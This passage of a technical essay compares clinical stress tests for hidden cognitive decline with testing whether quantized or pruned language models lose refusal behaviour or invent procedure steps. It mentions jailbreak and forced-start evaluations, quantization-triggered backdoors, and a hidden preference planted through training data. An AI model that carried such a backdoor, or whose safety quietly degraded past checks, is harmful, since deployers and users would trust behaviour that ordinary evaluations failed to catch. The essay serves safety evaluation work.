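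Finding no significant shift doesn't show that there is none, since a small test misses most real changes. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports on whether treatments were equivalent, 59 of which claimed equivalence merely because a test had found no significant difference.

The remedy is an equivalence margin, the largest shift the team is willing to accept. The build passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin. As *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* explains, this amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* adds that researchers should set and justify the margin beforehand. Someone who has already seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

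Kaya chose a margin of 5 points in either direction. In the forced start, the judge's labels gave an interval of −3.0 to +3.0 for the 4-bit Llama and −3.6 to +0.4 for Qwen3-4B, so both passed. With the same churn as Llama but only 150 prompts, the interval would have extended almost 6 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured shift of zero would have failed.

The margin also has to suit the original's compliance rate. When Kaya sent Qwen2.5-3B the plain harmful requests with no forced start, the original complied with 9 of 562 and the 4-bit build with 24. This shift of 2.7 points (interval 1.2 to 4.3) is within a 5-point margin, even though compliance more than doubled. Only 19 labels flipped, a churn of 3.4%, and with churn that low, the same 562 prompts could test a 2-point margin.

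### Checking the judge on both models

A judge that makes mistakes can create a shift where there is none, if it makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation

judged rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

For a refusal test, θ is the true share of compliant replies, q₁ is the share of those that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the original and the compressed model both comply with 40% of requests, and the judge has no false positives. If the judge flags 90% of the original's compliant replies but only 70% of the compressed model's, the judged rates are 36% and 28%, and the compressed model looks 8 points safer than the original.

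Fiedler found a real case in which one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions, but two judges scored it 11.5 and 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made the result worse. A team therefore needs people to label replies from both the original and the compressed model. It can't rely on a judge's published accuracy, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varies with the model, the type of attack and the topic.

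Kaya labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies without knowing which model had written which reply. These included every pair whose two replies the judge had labelled differently, plus random samples of those it had labelled the same. Each sampled pair counted for the unlabelled pairs it represented.

For Qwen2.5-3B, the estimated 4-bit shift was +6.2 points using the judge, +11.0 using the safety classifier Llama Guard and +19.4 using human labels. The human-label estimate has a wide interval, from 6.0 to 33.4, because most of it comes from a small sample. Among the pairs where the judge gave the two responses different verdicts, human labels marked only the 4-bit build as harmful in 34 and only the original in 9. That difference of 25 accounts for about 4 of the 19 points. The other 15 come from 50 sampled pairs. Each pair in the largest group represented about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points,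 so half a dozen labels could have produced most of the estimate. All three estimates indicate that the 4-bit build became more compliant, but the size of the change is uncertain.

Kaya, the study's author, also produced all the human labels. Kharinaev and colleagues used five linguists with experience of rating safety, whose agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If experts disagree that much, a second labeller would probably have disagreed with some of Kaya's labels.

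Nobody labelled the free-start replies by hand, so Llama's 10.3-point drop depends on the judge. The result has some support, since Llama Guard also found a drop, of 7.2 points, and the drop was unchanged when Kaya tripled the length limit on a subset of prompts so that fewer replies were cut off.

### Opposite shifts, and a build that only looked safer

By the judge's labels, in the free start, the 4-bit build of Llama complied with jailbreaks 10.3 points less often than its original. This was the only significant shift among the three builds in that setting. The build of Qwen2.5-3B complied 2.3 points less often, and that of Qwen3-4B 3.8 points more often. In the forced start, where the tester had begun a harmful reply, only the build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted significantly, continuing the reply 6.2 points more often than its original. Averaging over the three models would have hidden both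 significant shifts.

Llama's build looks safer than the original, but it also refused harmless requests more often. On 210 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, refusals rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while refusals of plain safe requests hardly changed. Kaya concludes that the build did not get better at detecting harm. The margin formula supports this, since the fall in compliance with harmful jailbreaks corresponds to a shift of 0.27 times the noise towards refusal, and the rise in refusals of harmless ones to a shift of 0.28 times. The build seems to have become more likely to refuse jailbreak-style requests by about the same shift whether or not they were harmful.

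Qwen3-4B also handled harmless requests differently after compression. Its 4-bit build refused 12.4% of the jailbreak-style ones, compared with 21.0% for the original. Kaya had not planned either comparison, so both need repeating, but they show why a team should run harmless prompts alongside harmful ones.

### Mirrored, shuffled, random and scaled errors

These shifts could have two explanations. Any error of that size may push Llama towards refusing, in which case the direction of the shift is a property of the model. Or the direction may depend on the particular errors that rounding made. To tell which was right, Kaya altered copies of the original models, changing their weights by amounts comparable to the rounding errors but in different patterns.

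The table shows how this works for the five weights in the earlier rounding example, with inputs of 1, 2, −2, 1 and 1.

| Version | Errors in the five weights | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0, +0.03, −0.04, −0.01, 0 | +0.13 |
| Mirrored | 0, −0.03, +0.04, +0.01, 0 | −0.13 |
| Half-size | 0, +0.015, −0.02, −0.005, 0 | +0.065 |
| Shuffled (one example) | −0.04, 0, 0, +0.03, −0.01 | −0.02 |

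In a single layer, mirroring the errors exactly reverses their effect, halving them halves it, and shuffling them can shift the output in either direction. A whole network may not behave so simply because its many layers interact, so Kaya tested whether refusals follow the single-layer pattern. The random versions replaced the errors with noise of the same overall size, and the table gives the average of three shuffled and three random copies. "Loss" is the fall in average log-probability on the original model's own harmless replies.

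| Error added to the original | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
| Half-size | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Double-size | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Shuffled | +0.6 | 0.167 | −4.8 | 0.067 |
| Random | +0.2 | 0.161 | +2.5 | 0.064 |

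In both models, the mirrored error shifted behaviour in the opposite direction, and the shift grew almost linearly with the dose. The shifts from the shuffled and random copies together averaged close to zero (+0.4 and −1.1 points). So the direction of the shift depends mainly on the specific rounding error, not just its size.

The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Neither mirrored shift is significant on its own, though each differs clearly from the real build's. Llama's shuffled copies averaged almost half the real shift, and individual copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. With only three copies of each kind, it is hard to say how much of Llama's shift any similar error would produce.

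Results from other 4-bit formats support the same conclusion. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's. MXFP4, which reduced likelihood the most in every model, did not change Qwen's forced-start behaviour but cut Llama's compliance by 16.0 points. The Q4_K_M builds showed no significant shift in either model, although they changed 12% to 16% of the labels. Each build has its own error, which could explain why even audits of the same model produce different results.

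Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found something similar for a behaviour unrelated to refusal. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas by training it on number sequences generated by a copy that favoured pandas. Before compression, the trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. One 4-bit method raised this to about 64% and another cut it to 29%, although the errors they introduced differed in size by no more than 4%. Shuffling the first method's errors left the preference at anywhere from a fifth to 1.6 times its original strength. Compression to 8 bits barely changed the preference.

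When Masud and Shefa instead trained the preference with text that openly mentioned pandas, it barely changed under either method. Developers usually teach refusals openly too, so refusals may be more stable than the hidden preference was. However, Kaya's results show that refusals can still change.

Random noise is an unreliable substitute for rounding even for measuring ordinary accuracy, so a team that wants to know how a build will perform has to test that build. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 61.8% after rounding but 50.0% after random noise of the same strength. In a smaller model, the rounded version scored between two noisy ones.

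Because the effect depends on the specific rounding error, someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well until it is rounded, so the origin of a build matters. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) tries to counter this kind of attack.

### What the dose results mean for the reserve analogy

In the threshold theory of reserve, damage has no visible effect until it passes a certain level. But in Llama, half the error already produced more than half of the shift in refusals, with no sign of a safe range below that. However, Kaya measured this on prompts where the original model complied 45% of the time, so many of its decisions were already nearly even between complying and refusing. A safe range would be more likely on requests that a model refuses by a wide margin, and Kaya did not vary the amount of error on those.

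The mirrored error is harder to reconcile with the analogy. In reserve theory, damage is an amount, and more of it is always worse. In these models, the same amount of error made refusals more or less common depending on its sign. Two builds with equal "doses" can therefore shift in opposite directions, so dose is a useful measure only when a tester scales one particular error up or down.

The half-size error in Llama looks like a strong case of hidden damage, because it changed compliance by 5.8 points but lowered likelihood by only 0.005, which Kaya considers probably too small for a perplexity check to detect. This can be explained without spare capacity. The original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own replies, so a small error in any direction lowers likelihood only slightly, just as a small step from a hilltop loses little height. Near the peak, the loss in likelihood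 grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error should cut the loss to about a quarter. It fell to 23% in Qwen and 13% in Llama. The refusal rate isn't at a peak, so halving the error only roughly halves the shift in refusals. As errors get smaller, their effect on the quality score therefore becomes undetectable well before their effect on the refusal rate does.

This is unmeasured damage by the earlier definitions, because an ordinary refusal test with 400 prompts revealed it. Qwen2.5-3B's losses are also unmeasured damage, because they were visible on plain harmful requests, though they were larger in the forced start.

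The model's internal activity did not give a reliable warning either. Kaya measured how far each build's activity had moved along the direction that separates refusing from complying. The real errors moved it the expected way in both models, but it had moved similarly in several builds whose behaviour had not changed.

One part of the analogy holds up better. Kaya describes a study by Razan and Shivam that compared real 4-bit errors with random noise and measured the original model's margin on the first token of each reply. The refusals that failed were those with the smallest margins in the original, so a small margin marks the decisions at risk, though it can't show which way a particular compressed model will shift them.

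## How clinicians test for decline that ordinary tests miss

A doctor has no undamaged copy of a patient for comparison, and *Cognitive reserve and memory markers in the dementia continuum* warns that cognitive reserve can make the usual dementia assessments unreliable. Clinicians have responded with challenge tests, in which they add a burden and observe its effect. They also test the same person repeatedly, or measure the damage itself.

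### The exercise test of the heart

A narrowed artery can carry enough blood for a heart at rest but too little for one that is working hard. An electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, may therefore look normal while the patient lies still and become abnormal on a treadmill. In this test, exercise is the load, an abnormal change in the recording counts as failure, and the baseline is the same patient's recording at rest.

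*Diagnostic Accuracy of Exercise Stress Testing, Stress Echocardiography, Myocardial Scintigraphy* (Sonaglioni, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025) pooled 104 studies of 16,824 people with symptoms. Every study used angiography, which images the arteries directly, to determine who had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

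| Test under load | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise test | 66% | 61% |
| Ultrasound of the heart | 81% | 85% |
| Scan with a radioactive tracer | 82% | 74% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 83% | 89% |

If 300 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the exercise test would detect 198 of them but also raise 273 false alarms, so fewer than half of the patients who tested positive would have the disease. Ultrasound would detect 243 and raise 105 false alarms. Because the imaging tests also put the heart under load, some with exercise and others with drugs, much of their advantage probably comes from measuring the heart's response better. All these figures may be too favourable, because Sonaglioni and colleagues found signs that small studies with good results were more likely to be published.

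Accuracy also depends on how researchers handle unclear results, such as those from patients who stop before their heart is working hard enough. In *Screening for Asymptomatic Coronary Artery Disease via Exercise Stress Testing*, a review of studies of people with diabetes, the exercise test had a sensitivity of 73% in studies that excluded unclear results and 43% in studies that did not mention them.

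### Memory tests that build up interference

The Loewenstein-Acevedo Scales for Semantic Interference and Learning (LASSI-L) test memory under load by having people learn two similar lists. *Detection of cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers changes of Alzheimer’s disease* describes the procedure. The patient reads aloud 15 words, all fruits, musical instruments or articles of clothing, and recalls them, first freely and then with the three categories as cues. A second round with the same list measures the most the patient can store. The examiner then presents 15 new words from the same categories, and the old words interfere with memory for the new ones. The patient also gets a second attempt at the new list.

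Suppose two patients each recall 13 words from the first list after two attempts. On the second list, the first patient recalls 8 words and then 12, while the second patient recalls 6 and then 7. Both show interference, which is normal and increases with age, but only the first patient recovers from it. The second patient's score on the first list shows that this patient can learn 13 of 15 words when no similar list interferes. Examiners also count intrusions, which are words from the first list that a patient gives when asked for the second.

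According to *Semantic Intrusion Errors Overcome the Impact of Literacy and Educational Attainment*, the failure to recover distinguishes healthy older people especially well from those with mild cognitive impairment, a decline too slight to count as dementia. *Different aspects of failing to recover from proactive semantic interference* linked this failure to how quickly people with such impairment progressed to dementia. The researchers in that study kept the LASSI-L out of the original diagnosis because a test used to decide who was impaired would partly have been predicting its own results.

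### Walking while counting

Walking seems automatic, but it draws on some of the same brain networks as attention and memory. Montero-Odasso, Sarquis-Adamson and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Dual-Task Gait With Incident Dementia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, asked 112 people with mild cognitive impairment to walk along a six-metre electronic walkway at their usual pace. The participants also walked it while counting backwards from 100, while subtracting sevens and while naming animals, and the order of the four walks was random. The researchers calculated the cost of the second task as

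cost = (usual speed − speed with the second task) / usual speed × 100

so someone who slows from 1.2 to 0.9 metres per second has a cost of 25%. Here the second task is the load, failure is a high cost, and each person's usual speed is the comparison. This keeps a naturally slow walker from failing merely for being slow.

Over an average of two years, 27 people developed dementia. Their average usual walking speed had been in the normal range at the start. People who slowed down a lot while counting backwards had 3.8 times the risk of the others, and people who slowed down a lot while naming animals had 2.4 times the risk.

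Whether the second task was necessary is less clear. People who walked slowly without a second task had 3.4 times the risk of dementia, and the study treated this as no association only because the 95% confidence interval (0.99 to 11.71) just included 1. The evidence for the second task is stronger when speed is treated as a continuous measure, because usual walking speed then predicted little. But ordinary tests of thinking and memory predicted dementia about as well as the walking test did. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for a large slowdown using the same 112 people, so the cut-offs would have to be confirmed in other groups of patients.

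Healthy people also slow down when they do two things at once. The table gives average speeds from a later study, *Dual-task turn velocity*, and the slowing calculated from those averages.

| Group | Usual speed (cm per second) | Speed with a second task | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 83.2 | 65.2 | 22% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 71.8 | 48.8 | 32% |
| Dementia | 63.5 | 42.6 | 33% |

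*Smaller cingulate grey matter* (Ali, Pieruccini-Faria and colleagues, 2025) puts the cut-off at 20% slowing, the level at which people with mild cognitive impairment are three times as likely to progress to dementia. The average healthy person in the table slows by more than 20%. A cut-off for one task and group therefore can't be applied to another, and a drop under load means little unless the tester knows how much healthy people drop under the same load.

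### Testing the limits

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin trained people extensively before making the task harder. They reasoned that training brings out abilities people don't normally use, so the differences that remain reflect what people are capable of. In *Further Testing of Limits of Cognitive Plasticity*, Baltes and Kliegl (1992) taught 16 people in their twenties and 19 people aged 66 to 80 to memorise lists of 30 words by imagining each word at a familiar landmark. The programme took 38 sessions over 16 months. As people improved, the time allowed for each word fell from 20 seconds towards one second.

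Both groups learned the technique, but training did not close the gap. By the end, the older group recalled an average of 14.3 words in the correct order, fewer than the 17.0 that the younger group had recalled soon after its first two lessons. Only one person in each group scored within the other group's range.

That experiment compared people by age rather than by health. Baltes, Kühl and Sowarka (1992) applied the approach to early dementia in *Testing for Limits of Cognitive Reserve Capacity*. They trained older people, all living independently, to solve figural reasoning problems. Only those classed as healthy in a psychiatric interview improved, and only the scores after training predicted who was at risk. A person fails this kind of test by not improving, so clinicians need both the person's score before training and the gains of healthy people who had the same training to interpret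 the result.

Küster, Kösel and colleagues (2016) shortened the procedure to 25 minutes. They tested the memory of 57 people with Alzheimer's disease and 94 without it, taught them a strategy and tested them twice more. Errors after the lesson identified patients with 93% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the later scores separated the groups better than the first scores did. However, doctors had already diagnosed these patients, and it is harder to find people whose decline is still hidden.

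### Drug challenges

A drug can put a load on one brain system. Scopolamine blocks some of the effects of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that memory depends on and that Alzheimer's disease disrupts early. Alber, Maruff and colleagues (2020), in *Disruption of cholinergic neurotransmission, within a cognitive challenge paradigm*, gave a very small dose of scopolamine (0.2 milligrams) to 63 people aged 55 to 75. All had a close relative with Alzheimer's and worried about their memory, but scored normally on ordinary tests. They learned a hidden path through a computer maze before the injection and repeated the task several times afterwards.

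A person failed if they had not returned to their earlier level within five hours. This rule allows for the temporary drop that the drug may cause in anyone. About 14 of the 31 people who failed had high levels of amyloid, the protein in Alzheimer's plaques, on a brain scan, compared with only about one of the 32 who passed. Alber and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67% for detecting amyloid, but they chose the cut-off that worked best for these same people. With only 15 high-amyloid participants, a new sample could easily give a lower sensitivity.

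People who passed the challenge and people who failed it had equal scores on a word-list memory test at the start. Twenty-seven months later, those who had passed scored higher because they had improved with practice. The scores of those who had failed had not clearly declined.

### Delirium as an unplanned stress test

Surgery and illness strain the brain and so act as unplanned tests of it. Some older patients respond with delirium, a sudden state of confusion. *Long-Term Cognitive and Functional Outcomes of Anesthesia and Surgery* explains that disturbances a healthy person tolerates can bring on delirium in someone with dementia, whose reserve is already low. Another review, *Postoperative Delirium After Cardiac Surgery*, recommends treating delirium as a sign of a vulnerable brain and monitoring these patients even after they recover.

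The main evidence comes from *Six-Year Cognitive Trajectory in Older Adults Following Major Surgery and Delirium* (2023), which followed 560 people aged 70 or over for up to six years after planned major surgery. About 24% developed delirium, according to Epocrates. Their cognition declined 40% faster than that of the other patients, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *Post-op delirium linked with faster cognitive decline* (2023) reports. On the study's scale, they lost about 1.4 points a year instead of 1.0.

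Delirium might have revealed an existing weakness, or it might itself have harmed the brain. The investigators quoted by HCPLive considered their results consistent with both. A follow-up study, *Rehospitalization and the Association of Postoperative Delirium With Cognitive Decline* (Hshieh, Kunicki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether later illness and frailty could explain the faster decline. Return visits to hospital were associated with worse cognition but did not explain the effect of delirium, according to Brown University's *Delirium after surgery is a strong predictor of cognitive decline* (2026). This doesn't rule out damage that was present before the operation.

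*Long-term clinical outcomes of delirium after hospital discharge*, which pooled many studies, suggests that such damage is common. After leaving hospital, people who had had delirium scored 0.69 standard deviations lower than those who had not. The groups' changes in score differed by only 0.19 standard deviations, so much of the gap was probably there already.

A planned challenge can put the same load on every patient, whereas the load from operations, drugs and infections varies. A patient who becomes delirious after a minor illness may have less reserve than one who becomes delirious after heart surgery. Delirium is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how severe the load was and how well the patient was doing beforehand.

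### Repeated testing and practice effects

Doctors can also look for decline without adding a load, by testing a person several times and checking whether their scores begin to fall faster than before. Krause, Sabia and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Association between major surgical admissions and the cognitive trajectory*, with 7,532 British adults who took up to five sets of tests between 1997 and 2016. The researchers estimated how much each person's trend changed after a hospital stay, so that someone who had always scored low would not count as having declined.

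Decline on two measures can be more informative than decline on one. In *Association of dual decline in cognition and gait speed*, people whose walking speed and word-list memory both declined had almost 25 times the dementia risk of people who declined in neither. Part of that difference is expected, because doctors diagnose dementia partly from memory loss.

People often do better the second time they take a test, and this practice effect can hide a decline. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* describes how the researchers in the delirium study corrected for it. They gave the same tests to 118 similar people who had not had surgery and used their gains to estimate the effect of practice. If the comparison group gains 3 points and a patient rises from 50 to 51, the patient has done 2 points worse than expected.

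This correction assumes that the patient would have benefited from practice as much as the comparison group did. *Dynamic modeling of practice effects across the healthy aging-Alzheimer’s disease continuum* found no measurable practice effect in people with mild cognitive impairment, so the missing 2 points might reflect an inability to learn from repetition rather than a loss of existing ability. That inability to learn is still a useful warning, as in the scopolamine study.

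### Measuring the damage directly

Biomarkers are physical signs of disease, such as proteins in the blood or on a brain scan. They don't depend on how well the patient performs on a test, so reserve can't hide the damage. *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217* evaluated a blood test for one form of the tau protein in 276 patients at a memory clinic. The researchers used two cut-offs, treating low results as negative, high results as positive and those in between as undecided. The test classified 72% of the patients as positive or negative, and 94.9% of those results agreed with tests of amyloid in the fluid around the brain and spine.

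A biomarker shows how much disease a person has but not how well they cope with it. Montero-Odasso and colleagues point out that the link between the amount of disease and dementia weakens with age. Katzman's ten high-scoring nursing home residents had many plaques, and a test for plaques alone would have grouped them with residents who had dementia. A doctor needs to measure both the damage and the person's performance under load to know how much reserve is left.

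### How hard the test should be

A challenge can be too easy to reveal damage or so hard that everyone fails. The earlier formula for refusals can illustrate this if the margin stands for a person's spare capacity. With the same numbers as before, a healthy person has a margin of 4, a person with hidden damage has a margin of 2.5, and the noise is 1.

| Load | Healthy person passes | Person with hidden damage passes | Difference (points) |
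|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 28.6 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 30.9% | 53.3 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 15.2 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 0.02% | 2.3 |

The test best distinguishes the two people at a load of about 3, where even the healthy person sometimes fails. At a load of 6, the test is almost as uninformative as it is with no load.

A test that uses a drug can impair healthy people too if the dose is too high. *Exploring the Evolving Role of Scopolamine in Pharmacotherapy* describes an experiment in which 0.6 milligrams of scopolamine, three times the dose that Alber and colleagues used, significantly impaired the memory of 12 healthy volunteers. An excessive load can also change what a test measures. Baltes and Kliegl left the four fastest speeds out of their analysis because they could not tell whether the older adults were still using the memory technique at those speeds.

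The right load also depends on how ill the patients are, because adding a load may reveal little more once a loss is obvious without one. Hosseini, Northey and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on dual-task sensor-based motion analysis*, found that people with dementia walked much more slowly than healthy people, by 2.35 standard deviations without a second task and 2.31 with one. The studies varied widely, but on average the second task did not widen this gap.

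Exercise tests raise the load in steps, often by 25 watts every two minutes, so the doctor doesn't have to guess the right load in advance. The doctor can then see the load at which problems begin, which is more informative than whether the patient passed at a single level.

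## Stress tests for compressed models

A tester can give a compressed model its own version of the treadmill test by adding a load to both the build and its original. The quantity of interest is the extra loss under load:

extra loss = (gap between original and build under load) − (gap without load)

Suppose the original model refuses 99% of plain harmful requests and 90% under some load, while the compressed model refuses 98% and 75%. The gap between them grows from 1 point to 15, so compression adds 14 points to the drop under load. Someone who tested only the compressed model would see a 23-point drop and blame compression for all of it, even though the original also drops 9 points.

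Ordinary models can give much worse answers under constraints that look trivial. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told chat models to avoid a single common word or punctuation mark, and the models' answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive.

### Long tasks and invented steps

An agent that carries out a procedure has to keep many steps in order and add none of its own. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested whether compressed models can still do this. They wrote artificial operating procedures, each with ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applied only under a certain condition. The model saw two procedures and had to list the exact steps of one. They counted a step as invented if it came from the study's full stock of steps but did not belong to the requested procedure. In the main version, each model answered 144 queries,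 one for each combination of 24 procedures, two versions of the condition and three random seeds.

Kennedy and Kennedy compared low-rank truncation with pruning. They also ran three checks that a team might use to accept a build: perplexity, accuracy on 513 MMLU questions, and fidelity, which is how closely the build's internal activity matches the original model's on random inputs. They set the perplexity limit at 1.15 times the original's. The table shows how much the number of invented steps per query changed from the original.

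| Model and compression | Perplexity relative to original | Change in invented steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, gentle low-rank | 1.069 | +1.73 (1.08 to 2.42) |
| Mistral 7B, heavier low-rank | 1.201 | +2.93 (2.15 to 3.75) |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 1.176 | −0.15 (−0.38 to +0.04) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gentle low-rank | 1.089 | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, heavier low-rank | 1.290 | +1.29 (0.74 to 1.88) |
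| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | 1.289 | +0.07 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Qwen3 8B, low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) |
| Qwen3 8B, pruned | 1.17 | 0.00 |

The lightly compressed Mistral model passed all the checks but then added an average of almost two false steps to each list. The pruned Mistral model added no false steps, even though it had a higher perplexity.

The abstract describes compressed builds from three model families that pass every check and then invent steps, but only Mistral clearly fits that description. The paper's table lists the Qwen build as within the perplexity limit, although its value of 1.17 is above the limit of 1.15, and the Qwen result comes from a smaller set of procedures. The lightly compressed Llama build stayed within the limit but showed no clear increase in invented steps. The difference between the two kinds of compression is better supported, because low-rank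 builds invented more steps than pruned builds of similar perplexity in all three models.

A moderately quantized build passed the test even though its perplexity had worsened more than that of a low-rank build that failed. But a more heavily quantized build generated 0.10 extra made-up steps per query (interval 0.03 to 0.20).

Another compressed Qwen model added 0.64 invented steps per query, even though it had done better in a fidelity comparison than a second compressed model whose cuts were spread at random. Beating another compressed model is weaker evidence of fidelity than matching the original would be.

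Steps that the model carries over from the second procedure count as invented, much like intrusions in the memory test with two similar lists. But Kennedy and Kennedy did not vary the load. Without results for a short procedure on its own, we can't tell whether the damage appears only in long or confusing tasks, so we can't yet call it masked. A proper stress test would use procedures of perhaps 3, 10 and 30 steps, with and without a second procedure, and would let the model act in a simulated system instead of only listing the steps.

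Long hostile input strains a model differently from a long task. In Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 140*, small Llama models withstood such input almost completely at 4 bits and above but failed at 2 bits.

### A screen that needs no test questions

Kennedy and Kennedy think that low-rank truncation does more harm because its errors have a common structure, whereas the errors from pruning are scattered. They turned this into a screen that uses only the two sets of weights. Subtracting the build's weights from the original's gives the error, and the screen calculates two numbers from it:

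coherent fraction = squared size of the error's eight strongest components / squared size of the whole error

error rate = squared size of the whole error / squared size of the original weights

The components come from the singular value decomposition, which low-rank truncation also uses. The screen flags a build only if the coherent fraction exceeds 0.007 and the error rate exceeds 0.01.

| Build | Coherent fraction | Error rate | Flagged | Failed the steps test |
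|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gentle low-rank | 0.0080 | 0.0159 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, heavier low-rank | 0.0079 | 0.0310 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral, pruned | 0.0054 | 0.0319 | No | No |
| Llama, gentle low-rank | 0.0090 | 0.0065 | No | No |
| Llama, heavier low-rank | 0.0090 | 0.0121 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, pruned | 0.0060 | 0.0073 | No | No |

Both the size of the error and how structured it is need to be measured. The pruned Mistral build has the largest error, but it is scattered, while the lightly compressed Llama build has a structured error that is too small to matter.

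The screen sorts all six builds correctly, but Kennedy and Kennedy chose the two limits after seeing these six results. With two adjustable limits and six cases, a perfect score is not hard to get. The error-rate limit rests on a single build, the gentle Llama one, because the coherent fraction alone separates the other five. The Qwen builds are missing from the table. Kennedy and Kennedy also calculated the two numbers for many other levels of truncation and pruning, which gives predictions about where failures should begin, but they did not run the steps test at those levels. They call the limits illustrative and do not claim that the screen can rank quantized builds. A team with a low-rank build could use the screen to decide what to test first, but a pass would not justify skipping the test.

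### Several demands at once

A prompt with several instructions is a language model's nearest equivalent to walking while counting. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six chat models of 7 to about 70 billion weights, with more than 35 checkpoints in all, using three kinds of 4-bit quantization and two kinds of pruning that remove half the weights. One of its ten benchmarks, IFEval, contains instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. One IFEval score is the share of single instructions that a model follows, and another is the share of prompts in which the model follows every instruction.

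Ning and colleagues divided each of the compressed model's scores by the original model's score on the same measure. The compressed model usually retained a larger share of the original's score for single instructions than for whole prompts. The researchers conclude that compression often causes a model to lose the ability to coordinate several requirements before it loses the ability to recognize each one.

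A compressed model may retain less of the original's score on combined instructions than on single ones, and arithmetic explains at least part of this difference. Suppose the original follows each instruction 95% of the time and the compressed model 90%, and that success on one instruction doesn't affect the others. The compressed model retains 95% of the original's score on single instructions. With three instructions, the original follows all of them 86% of the time and the compressed model 73%, so the compressed model retains only 85%, even though it has not become worse at combining instructions. To detect a loss of coordination, a tester has to compare the joint score with the one predicted from the separate scores. If the compressed model followed all three instructions only 60% of the time instead of 73%, combining them would have reduced its performance beyond what the separate scores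 predict.

Either way, the combination is useful because it is the more sensitive test. Ning and colleagues did not test refusals, so using it to test safety is a proposal. A tester could place an agent in a simulated folder with the instruction not to delete anything, then add zero, three or seven harmless instructions about naming, order and format. The agent would fail if it deleted a file. Running the same prompts without the prohibition would show whether the model can still do the work.

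### Added noise

A tester can also disturb the model instead of the prompt, by adding random noise to the weights or to the numbers passing between layers. The amount of noise is easy to set, and the test doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded. Kaya cites work by Shahani and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues in which noise weakened safety training, and a study by Peng and colleagues in which random changes to the weights within a certain range left average safety intact. A proposed stress test would add the same noise to a compressed model and its original and record how much noise each tolerates before refusals fail.

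Noise may be a rather crude test for this. In the earlier formula, a cleverly worded prompt lowers the margin, whereas noise only widens the scatter around it. For the same invented models as before, with average margins of 4 and 2.5 and a scatter of 1, adding independent noise of size 2 raises the scatter to √(1 + 4), or about 2.2.

| Added noise | Original refuses | Build refuses | Gap (points) |
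|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 86.8% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 89.7% | 78.5% | 11.2 |
| 5 | 78.4% | 68.8% | 9.6 |

Under noise, the gap never gets much above 11 points, whereas a load that lowered both margins by 3 opened a gap of 53. A noise test therefore needs more prompts to find the same damage. It also needs several random draws, because a single draw shifted the models' results by several points in either direction in Kaya's experiments.

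One form of internal noise occurs in normal use, when some programs round a model's cache to save memory. The cache stores intermediate results for all the earlier words while the model writes. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the cache in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Refusals dropped sharply at low precision. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They found that whether refusals collapse depends on whether the channels that carry the refusal signal are also the ones with extreme values, which are hard to round. Users may well combine a 4-bit model with a rounded cache, so this combination is worth testing separately and comparing with the original model using the same rounded cache.

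### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than its favourite. For a choice between two words with margin m, the chance of picking the preferred one at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Near zero temperature, a model with any positive margin picks the refusing word every time. At a temperature of 1, it picks that word 98.2% of the time with a margin of 4 and 92.4% of the time with a margin of 2.5. Over 50 replies to one prompt, a model with a margin of 4 would start to comply about once, and a model with a margin of 2.5 about four times. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 can therefore reveal a smaller margin in a model that always refuses at temperature zero, even if the tester can't read the probabilities.

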